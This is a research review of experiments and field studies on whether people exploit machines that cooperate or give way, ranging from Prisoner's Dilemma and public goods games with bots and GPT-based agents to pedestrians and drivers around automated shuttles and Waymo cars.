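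S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, so it was not a machine that simply yields. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* points out that without messages, S# often failed to win people's cooperation. Because the screen hid the partner's identity, these results show what a machine can achieve through its behavior, but not how people treat a partner they know to be a machine.

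In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) varied who the partner was separately from what players were told about the partner. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, about half with a bot called S++ and half with another person. Within each half, the researchers told some players truthfully whether their partner was a human or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

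Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% of rounds with humans, counting both partners who were labeled correctly and those who were labeled falsely. Bots got more cooperation mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game, while the bots kept it steady. Telling players that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. Bots therefore got more cooperation than real humans when they passed as human, but lost that advantage when players were told they were bots.

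The label made no detectable difference in the first round. In the second and third, players cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same moves. This would fit with people feeling less obliged to return a machine's cooperation, as the second players in Trust seemed to. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap grew after the first round. The researchers also did not ask players what they expected, so the ten-point difference could come from exploitation, distrust or both.

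Some of the gap may also come from how the bots reacted. S++ began with an aspiration level equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation. It lowered that level as people defected, and lowered it further when they knew it was a bot. Lower aspirations make S++ less likely to seek mutual cooperation, so players' initial prejudice against bots could lead to still more defection. S++ also punishes prolonged defection, so nobody in this experiment faced a yielding machine.

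Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to remove the prejudice by telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These players behaved much like those who hadn't read the advice. The advice was probably sound, since players who cooperated more with the bots also tended to earn more. Hiding the bot's identity works, but a bot can't ask each partner for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. The researchers conclude that people would have to agree on a general policy in advance.

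In repeated games in Spain, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a wider gap than this one, and they did record predictions. Repetition alone evidently doesn't make people treat machines as they treat each other.

### Talking to a chatbot before playing

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether conversation affects exploitation. In the March 2026 version of their paper, 126 participants in a laboratory at Lancaster University each played seven repeated games against a chatbot running on the language model GPT-5.2. They were told it was a chatbot, and it started each game with no memory of earlier ones. Some participants could chat with it for three minutes before the first round of each game, and the others for two minutes before every round.

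For comparison, the researchers used data on 108 people who had played with other people in an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. With one chat per game, cooperation between people rose from 60% in the first three games to 94% in the last three. With a chat before every round, it rose from 74% to 99%. Cooperation with the AI began higher, at 79% and 83%, but barely changed, ending at about 82% in both conditions. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with an AI but never come to trust it the way they trust each other.

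That conclusion depended on comparing two groups of people from different experiments. The human pairs had shorter chats, of 40 seconds before every round or two minutes before the first. According to the paper's October 2026 revision, they also played under different rules. One time in ten, the computer recorded the opposite of a player's choice and awarded points based on the recorded move. This should have made cooperation harder, because it raises the threshold for *q* from 0.27 to 0.40. Yet the human pairs cooperated more than the people who played with the AI, so something else about the earlier experiment may have encouraged cooperation.

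In the revised version, which covers 234 participants, Anwar and Georgalos added their own human pairs and a group that played with the AI without chatting.

| Partner and chat | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation in the last three games |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 55% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% | 80% |

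The new human pairs ended at 80% rather than 99%, and the AI's apparent disadvantage disappeared. Over all rounds, people cooperated about eight points more with the AI than with a human (*p* = 0.051). In the last three games, they cooperated three points more with the AI (*p* = 0.56), which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly seven points less to 13 points more.

People cooperated as much with the AI as with humans, but they may have cooperated less with it than they would have with a human who played just as well. The AI behaved better than people do, opening with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and seldom defecting first. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues varied the partner's conduct and its label separately, so they could measure the effect of each, whereas Anwar and Georgalos changed both together.

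One conversation raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added less than one point. The AI rarely defected first, so the players had few breakdowns in cooperation to repair by talking.

Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human defected first in 99.6% of those. Anwar and Georgalos see this as consistent with the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found, and say that it disappears with communication. The experiment can't confirm either point, because the researchers didn't ask players what they expected the AI to do and had no human pairs play without chat. We therefore don't know whether people would have treated a human any better. Repeated defection also didn't benefit players, since without chat the AI almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average.

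#### Which rules players followed

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which rules players were following. They took a short list of rules, such as "always defect" and grim trigger, and found the mix that best fit everyone's choices, allowing for occasional slips. Without chat, an estimated 40% of people playing with the AI always defected and 40% played grim trigger. With one chat per game, the estimates were 2% and 56%.

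With a chat before every round, the method classed 40% of people as always cooperating with the AI, but only 15% as always cooperating with a human. With humans, the most common rule was *tit for tat*, which means copying the partner's last move. These results are weak evidence that people are more forgiving towards an AI, because people who always cooperate, play tit for tat or play grim trigger all behave identically until their partner defects. In the games with AI chat, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, so the method had little data for telling these strategies apart. In the March version, which used the earlier human pairs and only the last three games, the pattern was reversed, with 71% classed as always cooperating with a human and 12% with the AI.

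#### Promises and threats

When their partner cooperated, players in the AI games kept their promises to cooperate in return at least 94% of the time. They carried out threats to punish only half the time. These figures combine people's messages with the chatbot's, and the chatbot stated far more rules than people did. Only 21% of people's contributions to the chats before the first round contained a rule. The chatbot may therefore account for much of the high rate of kept promises.

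*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) gives more direct evidence about people's promises, from a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80% to 90% of participants agreed, and more than 75% kept their promise, with both AI and human partners. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person.

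Conversation may help a machine less if it always yields. GPT-5.2 stated conditions and usually enforced them. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang and colleagues report that their fair agent drew about as much cooperation as a human did, but messages were not enough for their helpful agent to do the same.

### When the machine is one member of a group

In a public goods game with both people and machines, a player can't exploit the machines without also exploiting the people. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one bot in each group and gave every member 100 tokens a round. The computer multiplied the tokens they contributed to a common pool by 1.5 and divided the result equally among the four, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every member. A player who kept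 all 100 tokens instead of contributing them gained 62.5 and left each of the other three members 37.5 worse off. Two of those three were people, so even a player willing to exploit machines took mostly from humans.

The groups played ten rounds, and the analysis included 236 participants. The researchers labelled the bot as human in some groups and as AI in others. Under each label, the bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. Players did not know which rule it followed.

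People's contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40, whichever label the bot had. The estimated effect of the AI label was −0.4 tokens (90% confidence interval −3.8 to +3.0). Mutzner and colleagues had expected people to contribute less alongside an AI, but concluded from a test they had not preregistered that any effect was smaller than five tokens. People gave more after rounds in which the rest of the group had given more, and this pattern was also similar under both labels.

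After each round, players saw only the group's total contribution and their own earnings. If the total was high, they couldn't tell whether the bot or another person had been generous, so they could hardly exploit or reward the bot for yielding. People contributed almost as much alongside a bot that gave nothing as alongside one that gave everything.

Mutzner and colleagues recorded players' predictions of their partner's choice in a single Prisoner's Dilemma that followed. Between 10% and 20% of players defected on a partner they expected to cooperate, with similar rates under both labels. But the instructions described this partner as another member of the group, so the result doesn't show how people would treat the AI itself.

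#### Groups made up entirely of supposed machines

Anonymous feedback doesn't always stop people from treating machines worse, though. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Every player was human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines, so differences in how machines play couldn't affect the comparison. In one condition, players saw only the group total, as in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, but here they contributed less when they thought their partners were machines, by 2.4 to 4.0 tokens (95% confidence interval).

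In an exploratory comparison, the researchers told players that only one or two of the others were machines, and the gap did not appear. The presence of other humans may therefore explain the single-bot result better than the hidden contributions do. This explanation would also fit the finding that people give more when a human stands to lose. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to put one AI in a mostly human group and show everyone what it gave. Makovi and colleagues showed individual contributions only when all three partners were supposedly machines, and the gap remained in that condition, at 1.5 to 5.8 tokens.

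The researchers also let players pay to reward or punish each other after each round. Either option alone raised contributions but did not close the gap between contributions to humans and to supposed machines. With both available, the researchers found no credible gap (the interval ran from −1.5 to 2.3 tokens). Compared with having one option, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens. It also seemed to lower contributions to humans by one token, although that drop could easily be chance. The gap may therefore have closed partly because people treated humans slightly worse.

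Players' reactions to rewards suggest why rewards alone were not enough. People who received two or three rewards from supposed humans kept contributing about as much as before. Those who received them from supposed machines cut their contributions in the next round, as if testing whether the rewards would keep coming. This stopped when punishment was also possible, even though players punished at no more than about 4% of opportunities. Makovi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs confirming in a new experiment. It resembles the behavior of a driver who discovers that a car will brake and then tries pulling out a little later each time.

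### Keeping cooperation and exploitation apart

People can cooperate more with one partner than another and still be equally ready to exploit both. In the experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, players cooperated with partners labelled female 59% of the time and with those labelled male 40% of the time, counting humans and AI together. They also exploited the female-labelled partners more often, in about 20% of choices compared with 11%. Players expected much more cooperation from partners labelled female, which gave them more chances to exploit it. Among players who expected cooperation, about 28% defected whichever label the partner had, so the labels apparently didn't change how players responded to expected cooperation.

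The table below therefore lists the machine penalty separately from the evidence on exploitation. "Not detected" means that the researchers found no clear penalty, though in most cases a small one could still exist.

| Conditions | Machine penalty | Evidence on exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| One choice after the partner has trusted the player, United States (Karpus and colleagues) | Appears: 75% cooperate with a human, 34% with an AI | More exploitation of the AI |
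| The same choice in Japan (Karpus and colleagues) | Shrinks: 66% and 56%, within chance | No clear difference |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with gender labels (Bazazi and colleagues) | Not detected: 51% and 48% | More exploitation of the AI |
| Repeated games in Spain (Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues) | Appears | More exploitation of the AI by players who expect cooperation |
| Repeated game without talk, partner identified as a bot (Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues) | Appears: about 10 points | Expectations not recorded |
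| Repeated game with chat before every round (Anwar and Georgalos) | Not detected: 76% with a human, 85% with an AI | Expectations not recorded |
| Messages before each choice, new partner every round (*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*) | Vanishes with a fair agent, appears with one that always cooperates | Cooperation rates alone can't show it |
| Group with one member labelled AI, only totals visible (Mutzner and colleagues) | Not detected: less than 5 tokens out of 100 | Players could not single out the AI |
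| Group in which all partners are supposedly machines (Makovi and colleagues) | Appears, and remains with rewards alone or punishments alone | Expectations not recorded |
| The same group with both rewards and punishments (Makovi and colleagues) | Not detected | Expectations not recorded |

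## Observing behaviour around vehicles that give way

The results of the laboratory games may not carry over to *automated vehicles*, which software drives with or without a person on board. Players who misjudged the machine risked losing a small bonus, whereas a pedestrian who misjudges a car can be killed. The pedestrian also has only a second or two to decide, and no instructions explaining how the car works. Researchers have tested whether the results carry over by questioning people in the street, staging encounters and analysing recordings of traffic.

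### A crossing as a game of chicken

Adam Millard-Ball, a transport planner and economist, made the best-known prediction. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises an article that went online that year and appeared in print in 2018. He argues that on most streets today, pedestrians give way to cars even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, and it obeys the law, so he predicts that pedestrians can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has room to brake.

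According to The Register's *Programmed for safety, automated vehicles promise slow going* (2016), people who don't know that automated cars give way will discover it when they meet them. Pedestrians then have a reason to step out first and make the car stop, and cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane. In dense city centres, the cars stop so often that they become a slow way to travel.

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, put illustrative numbers on the pedestrian's choice. Waiting costs her 1, crossing in front of a car that stops gains her 1, and being hit costs her 1,000. If the car stops with probability *p*, crossing is the better choice when

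*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > −1

which is true when *p* is above 99.8%. A one in 500 chance that the car won't stop is enough to keep her on the kerb. In the Chicken game with points, the threshold was only 40%, because the worst outcome was earning nothing. Millard-Ball's argument therefore needs people to be almost certain that the car will stop. If they have even slight doubts, they will go on waiting.

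Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three outcomes that Millard-Ball considers possible. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping people off at the edge. Governments might respond with fences and fines for jaywalking. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians wait. Millard-Ball said in HERE's *Can pedestrians rule the roads?* that the technology was too young to know what streets would be like in 10 or 20 years, and that the model explores theoretical outcomes. But researchers can already test the model's initial predictions that people will take priority over automated vehicles more often than over human-driven ones, and will do so more as they learn how the vehicles behave.

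### Learning that a shuttle will stop

Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, studied how people behaved around small self-driving buses in Oslo and in Kongsberg, a Norwegian town of about 22,000 people. The buses ran at no more than 18 km/h and carried a safety steward. The researchers expected people to be wary at first and to begin exploiting the buses after two or three months. They thought people might later become considerate again, because a bus that can't make others give way may seem weak, and many people think it wrong to bully the weak.

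Researchers interviewed 516 people in Kongsberg and 549 in Oslo, in four rounds that began before the buses started running. Only people who met the bus more than once a month answered questions about how they dealt with it, so the groups for those questions are small.

Cyclists in Oslo behaved roughly as predicted. Between June and September 2019, the share who said they never yielded to the bus rose from 3% (one cyclist out of 32) to 30%. More cyclists in June than in September said they didn't know how they behaved, but among those who gave an answer, average reported yielding also fell, from 6.7 to 4.3 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). Cyclists also agreed more in September that they often crossed ahead of the bus because they knew it would stop, which comes close to describing exploitation. But the average answer rose only from 2.2 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale, so most cyclists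 still didn't say this of themselves.

The other groups showed no clear change in that direction. Pedestrians in Kongsberg said they usually gave way, and on one question about crossing the street they reported yielding more in September than in June. Most cyclists there said they gave way even when the rules required the bus to. The share who said they never did so rose from 17% to 27%, but with only 62 cyclists, the researchers could not distinguish the change in the cyclists' answers from chance.

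Interviewers also asked about fairness, a question few of the economic games included. Clear majorities in both cities agreed that people should give way to the bus and not force it to stop. In Oslo, most cyclists still agreed in September, when nearly a third said they never yielded. Those cyclists may have rejected the rule, or some may have believed in it and broken it anyway. Politeness may have raised agreement, especially in Kongsberg, a centre of the technology industry. Some people there told an interviewer that it was not acceptable in the city to be negative about new technology.

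Millard-Ball's argument may have received so little support because people weren't certain enough that the bus would stop for them. Between 15% and 25% said they were not sure it would, and people did not become more certain over time. They had good reason to doubt it, because video from Oslo showed that the bus often failed to yield to pedestrians and cyclists when the rules required it to.

Pedestrians may also have had little to gain by going first. Stepping aside in a pedestrian street takes almost no effort, so people may care about avoiding a collision or a standstill but not about who goes first. Bjørnskau and colleagues add that people in a small town recognise each other, so rudeness has worse consequences.

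These answers are all self-reported, but video of the Oslo buses also showed pedestrians and cyclists being careful and tending to yield. Drivers may behave differently. Bjørnskau and colleagues cite another Norwegian trial in which drivers gave way to automated vehicles less often than to ordinary ones.

### When people are sure that the car will stop

Şahin and colleagues told their 36 participants that automated cars would always yield, while human drivers might not. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and delivered pizza across a busy street, earning extra points for arriving in time. In each trial they could cross through a gap of about three seconds between two groups of cars, or wait until all the cars had passed. The first car after the gap was either automated or human-driven.

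The estimated probability of crossing was 73% in front of an automated car and 26% in front of a human-driven one. The difference fits Millard-Ball's argument, but it doesn't show whether people felt freer to take advantage of a machine or were simply less likely to be hit by one.

The researchers let participants signal to the human driver with a gesture, which made the driver stop half the time. They then compared the automated cars with human-driven cars that would stop if asked. The difference disappeared, with crossing probabilities of 71% and 72%, as participants took priority over whichever car would stop. In the Trust game, by contrast, American players expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a person but exploited the AI more.

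Although the crossing rates were equal, participants may have been less polite around automated cars, stepping out without first signalling to ask a driver to let them through. The program also controlled the "human" drivers, so participants had no real person to be considerate towards. The second comparison excluded trials in which participants had crossed early in front of a human-driven car or the driver would have ignored them, so random assignment no longer fully protected it from bias.

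Şahin and colleagues also tested whether other people's presence restrained participants. A virtual police officer, who caught them half the time, reduced the probability of crossing from 38% to 16%. The researchers found no clear sign that this effect depended on who was driving. A mother and child waiting at the kerb made no difference overall.

#### A real car with a false label

Drivers are less likely to be hurt than pedestrians, so they may take advantage of a car even when they are less certain that it will give way. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested drivers' reactions on a quiet road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Their 18 participants, all men, sat in their own cars at the roadside while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. Each participant lowered his hand at the last moment when he would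 still pull out in front of it. The *critical gap* is the time the Prius would have needed to reach him from that point.

The same professional driver drove the Prius in every run. In some runs, the car had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a sticker reading "Self-driving", and the driver held the wheel low so his hands were harder to see. Participants indicated significantly smaller critical gaps for the supposedly automated car (*p* = 0.001). Since the car and driver were the same, participants were relying on the label rather than on anything they had seen the car do.

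Before the last three runs with the "self-driving" car, some participants read that it avoided risks and could predict what other road users would do. Their average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, so at 40 km/h they would let the car come about 14 metres closer. Others read that the car could not always detect its surroundings, and their average hardly changed (6.7 and 6.5 seconds). A maker that advertises how safely its cars drive may therefore encourage people to pull out in front of them. The evidence is thin, since each group had only eight or nine people and the groups did not differ significantly after reading the information.

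The participants also followed and overtook the Prius. After overtaking, those who had read the favourable description moved back into the lane 1.3 seconds ahead of it, compared with 1.7 seconds before they were given any information. But the label made no clear difference to how closely participants followed the car or how much room they left beside it. The differences appeared only when the Prius was approaching from behind and would have had to react, as if drivers were relying on the machine to keep a safe distance.

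The participants never pulled out in front of the approaching car, so lowering a hand a second late put them in no danger. Most of them worked in science or technology. They could also see someone in the driver's seat, and said this reassured them.

### When the machine gives way for the driver

In Millard-Ball's argument, the machine gives way to people outside it. Many cars already have systems that brake or swerve on the driver's behalf, and these may change how drivers treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people steer small robot cars over the internet, driving towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds. Players earned up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly, and a car that left the road lost 75% of its speed.

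In the basic game, players had to avoid each other themselves. In other versions, both cars automatically stopped before an obstacle, swerved at the last moment, or did both. Some pairs could also send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!"

| Assistance in both cars | Rounds in which one driver gave way, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, with messages |
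|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | similar to automatic braking | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave players time to work out who should go first, and more of them gave way. Players with automatic steering almost always drove straight on until both cars swerved.

The payoffs explain much of this. Let *b* be the value of driving straight through, *c* the loss from swerving, and *c\** the loss from being steered off the road by the system. Two players who both go straight collide and earn nothing without automatic steering, but each earn *b* − *c\** with it. If *c\** is no greater than *c*, going straight is never worse than giving way, whatever the other player does, so the system turns Chicken into a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

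Players with automatic steering crashed less and, in the groups with messages, earned an average of 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents without assistance. But they took turns less often. The payoffs don't fully explain this, because when the cars had both automatic steering and automatic braking, being steered cost more than giving way, and taking turns again paid best. Yet players with both systems who could send messages took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, far less often than those with automatic braking alone or no assistance.

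The effect also persisted after the assistance ended. In 15 further pairs, the researchers switched off automatic steering after five rounds and told the players. One-sided yielding did not increase significantly in the remaining five rounds, although with so few pairs they could have missed a slow recovery. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 120 pairs, in which people communicated and reciprocated more when using real robot cars than virtual ones. But automatic steering again made players more self-interested, and this outweighed the benefit of using real cars.

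Both drivers in these experiments were people with the same equipment, so nobody exploited a yielding machine. But the results suggest that people can become less courteous to each other when a machine makes courtesy unnecessary. Drivers who get used to cutting off driverless taxis might also treat human drivers worse, but these experiments didn't test that, because the assistance was in the players' own cars.

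### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, studied drivers who did not know that anyone would analyse their driving. They used 25,906 recordings, each about nine seconds long, that Waymo cars had made of the traffic around them. A program searched these for cut-ins, in which a driver changes lanes and moves in ahead of another vehicle, and found 706 in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles nearby.

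For each one, the researchers measured the *accepted gap*, the distance to the vehicle behind at which a driver is willing to cut in. They measured it from bumper to bumper when the car crossed into the new lane.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the vehicle behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
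| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to under 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowdown of the vehicle behind, next 2 seconds | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

The median gap was about two metres shorter in front of the Waymo, a difference that chance would almost never produce in samples of this size. The two groups still overlap a lot. If we picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time.

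Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, whereas these very short gaps should also have been more common if drivers were simply bolder with it. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking keeps such small gaps from lasting. The mix of roads could also be responsible. Cut-ins in front of the Waymo were mostly at highway speeds, while the others also included many on slower city streets, which could have made both very short and very long gaps more common among them.

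The speeds also make the short gaps less alarming. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo, the other car was at least as fast, so the gap was steady or growing. One passage of the paper describes the Waymo as the faster car, but the paper's speed measurements and worked example show the opposite. At the median speed advantage, the gap would grow by almost two metres a second. A car that is ahead and faster is pulling away, although Alhuraish and colleagues take the larger speed difference as a sign that drivers were closing in on the Waymo and expected it to make room. In the 61 cases where the Waymo was catching up, the median time to a collision at constant speed was about ten seconds, no shorter than for human-driven vehicles.

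The cut-ins still carried some risk. Traffic around the Waymo was moving faster, and a car covers more ground at higher speed before its brakes take effect. Dividing the median gaps by the approximate speed of the vehicle behind gives about 0.6 seconds for the Waymo and 1.0 seconds for the others, a bigger relative difference than in metres. The driver in front may also brake after cutting in. In one case the researchers describe in detail, a car entered the lane 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo and slowed sharply. The gap shrank to five metres, and the cars were 1.1 seconds from a collision before the Waymo's braking restored a safe distance.

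The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. They did not match the speed of the car cutting in or the density of traffic. The Waymo also keeps a longer distance from the car ahead than most drivers do, which changes the spaces available to cut into. For the Waymo, the paper reports a median smallest distance during the lane change of 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at entry. That is impossible if both are bumper-to-bumper distances, so the researchers probably measured one of them differently.

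The results don't show whether drivers cut in front of Waymos more often than in front of other cars. The human-driven group has more cut-ins, but each recording contains one Waymo and an unstated number of other vehicles.

### Exploitation or accurate reliance

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo because they know it won't speed up to keep them out. Or they may have learned, perhaps without thinking about it, that it brakes smoothly and reliably, so a shorter gap in front of it is less dangerous. A recording of the driver would look exactly the same in either case.

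When people are given more safety, they often offset some of it by taking more risks. In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, Hulse compares Millard-Ball's argument to the theory that describes this behaviour, *risk compensation*. Someone who takes more risks around an automated car for this reason may not intend to exploit it.

The two explanations differ in what the other vehicle loses. If a car cuts in and pulls away, the Waymo behind it may lose nothing, and then nobody has exploited it. If the Waymo has to brake, it loses time, and a driver who expected that and cut in anyway has acted selfishly. In the recordings, the median Waymo lost 2.4 km/h, only 1 km/h more than the median human-driven vehicle, so most of these drivers slowed the Waymo very little, whatever their motives.

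They also differ in how a driver would treat another human driver. If she cuts in closely ahead of a machine because she trusts it to brake well, she should cut in just as closely ahead of a human driver she trusts equally. Şahin and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in virtual reality, and the difference between human and machine disappeared. Nobody has yet made this comparison on the road.

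Riley Rojas, the Austin driver, is clearly exploiting Waymos, because she says she expects them to stop. But she is one person describing her own driving in a video, and the recordings include no such statement from any of the 706 drivers who cut in front of a Waymo. Some may not have noticed what kind of car it was. Waymo's researchers described the recordings in 2021, so the drivers probably had less practice with driverless cars than Rojas, and the cars had not yet received the update that made them more assertive.

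Some evidence about following distances suggests that drivers rely on automated cars, or at least do not exploit them. Soni and colleagues review small road tests in which drivers followed an automated car more closely than a human-driven one, although they found no such difference themselves. Following a car closely doesn't make it give way, so these drivers probably just found the automated car easy to predict. In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), people kept shorter distances and drove more steadily as the share of automated vehicles around them rose. The study attributes this to "social contagion", in which drivers copy the traffic around them, so shorter gaps can spread without anyone deciding to take advantage of a machine.

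### Pedestrians who give way more

Another analysis of recorded traffic suggests the opposite of what Millard-Ball predicted. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for near-collisions between pedestrians and vehicles in 250,000 short recordings from six American cities. An automated car made each recording, and its sensors were visible enough for pedestrians to recognise it as a test car. The researchers trained one computer model to behave like the pedestrians who met this car and another to behave like those who met human-driven vehicles, then used the models to generate many new encounters.

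In these encounters, simulated pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles and had fewer conflicts with them. The simulated pedestrians also reacted faster to automated vehicles and crossed more slowly in front of them. If real pedestrians do the same, they are more cautious around automated vehicles, at least when a collision is close.

But the yielding rates come from the models, not from counts of what people did in the street. The sample is also limited to near-collisions, so it probably leaves out pedestrians who step out well ahead of a car that brakes early, and these are the pedestrians Millard-Ball had in mind. The analysis is therefore better evidence about how people react to danger than about how often they take advantage of a car that yields in good time.

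Its results agree with other research on pedestrians. Pu and colleagues cite observations of people hesitating to cross because they couldn't tell what an automated vehicle was about to do, and field experiments in which people waited for the vehicle to slow down before crossing. Given the 99.8% threshold, we would expect this from people who are not yet certain. Drivers are protected by their cars, so they have less to fear and need less certainty, which may be why the signs of people taking advantage are clearer among them. The Oslo cyclists had no such protection, but the bus they rode in front of was slow.

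### Checklist for a field study

A city or manufacturer that wants to know whether people exploit its vehicles could use these questions to plan a study or judge an existing one.

- Can people tell that the car is driverless? If they can't, their behaviour shows nothing about how they treat machines. Researchers can stop some of them afterwards and ask, or add and remove a visible label on the same car, as Soni and colleagues did.
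- Does the car really give way? Researchers should count how often it yields when someone takes its turn, and ask people how sure they are that it will. The Norwegian buses failed on both counts.
- Are speeds matched? The comparison should match the speeds of both vehicles, and also the road and the density of traffic. Gaps should be in seconds as well as metres.
- Which gaps did people turn down? A driver may accept a short gap because she is bold or because traffic offered her nothing better. The gaps she let pass help to distinguish the two.
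- What did the other vehicle lose? Hard braking and lost seconds show that someone took something from it, which a short gap alone does not.
- Is intent measured? Researchers can ask people what they expected the car to do, and whether they would have gone ahead of a human driver who was just as certain to stop. A driver who would have waited for the person but not for the machine is exploiting the machine in the narrower sense that Karpus and colleagues gave the term.

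## Choosing how readily an agent should cooperate

A firm that sends a software agent to bargain with its suppliers has to decide how the agent should treat people who may take advantage of it. The agent can always cooperate, look after only the firm's interests, or do something in between. Wang and colleagues tested all three approaches on people in 2024 and published the results in National Science Review in April 2026 as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*.

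### Three personas in one game

The 1,152 participants were students in three Chinese cities. Half knew from the start whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". This half formed four groups of 144, one paired with people and three with agents running on the language model GPT-4. Everyone played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each time, and partners exchanged messages twice before each choice.

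Two cooperators earned 70 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 80 and the other earned 10. Defecting therefore earns 30 − 20*p* points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates with probability *p*. The gain is 30 points against a partner who always defects and 10 points (0.6 yuan, or about eight US cents) against one who always cooperates. A player who cared only about money had the least to gain from defecting when her partner always cooperated.

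The three kinds of agent had identical instructions apart from one short passage. The cooperative agent was told to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own, and to assist without competing. The selfish agent was told to care only about its own payoff. The agent that the researchers called "fair" was told to maximise its own payoff while also caring about fairness and about its partner's payoff and feelings, though less than about its own.

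Each agent had to work out what each choice would earn both sides and write a short message to persuade its partner. Before choosing, it reviewed the earlier rounds and considered whether to trust its current human partner. The instructions did not tell it to cooperate, make promises or keep them.

### What people agreed to and what they did

| Partner | Cooperation compared with a human partner | Cohen's *d* | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the player broke | Agreements the partner broke |
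|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Fair agent | −3.8 points | −0.11 | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | −16.9 points | −0.52 | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | −26.5 points | −0.97 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium-sized effect. Only the fair agent received about as much cooperation as a human. Its 3.8-point shortfall could easily be chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points less than a human to 5 points more, so a moderate shortfall is still possible.

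The personas had little effect on whether people agreed to cooperate, but a large effect on whether they kept the agreement. Multiplying the percentages shows that players both agreed to cooperate and kept their word in 41% of rounds with a human, 38% with a fair agent, 26% with a cooperative agent and 17% with a selfish one. These rates differ by nearly as much as the overall cooperation rates do, so almost all of the gap in cooperation comes from broken promises.

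The same percentages give a rough estimate of what each side earned after an agreement, assuming the two players' choices in a round were unrelated.

| Partner | Partner's average points | Player's average points | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 51 | 51 | 103 |
| Fair agent | 38 | 71 | 109 |
| Cooperative agent | 29 | 77 | 106 |
| Selfish agent | 41 | 46 | 87 |

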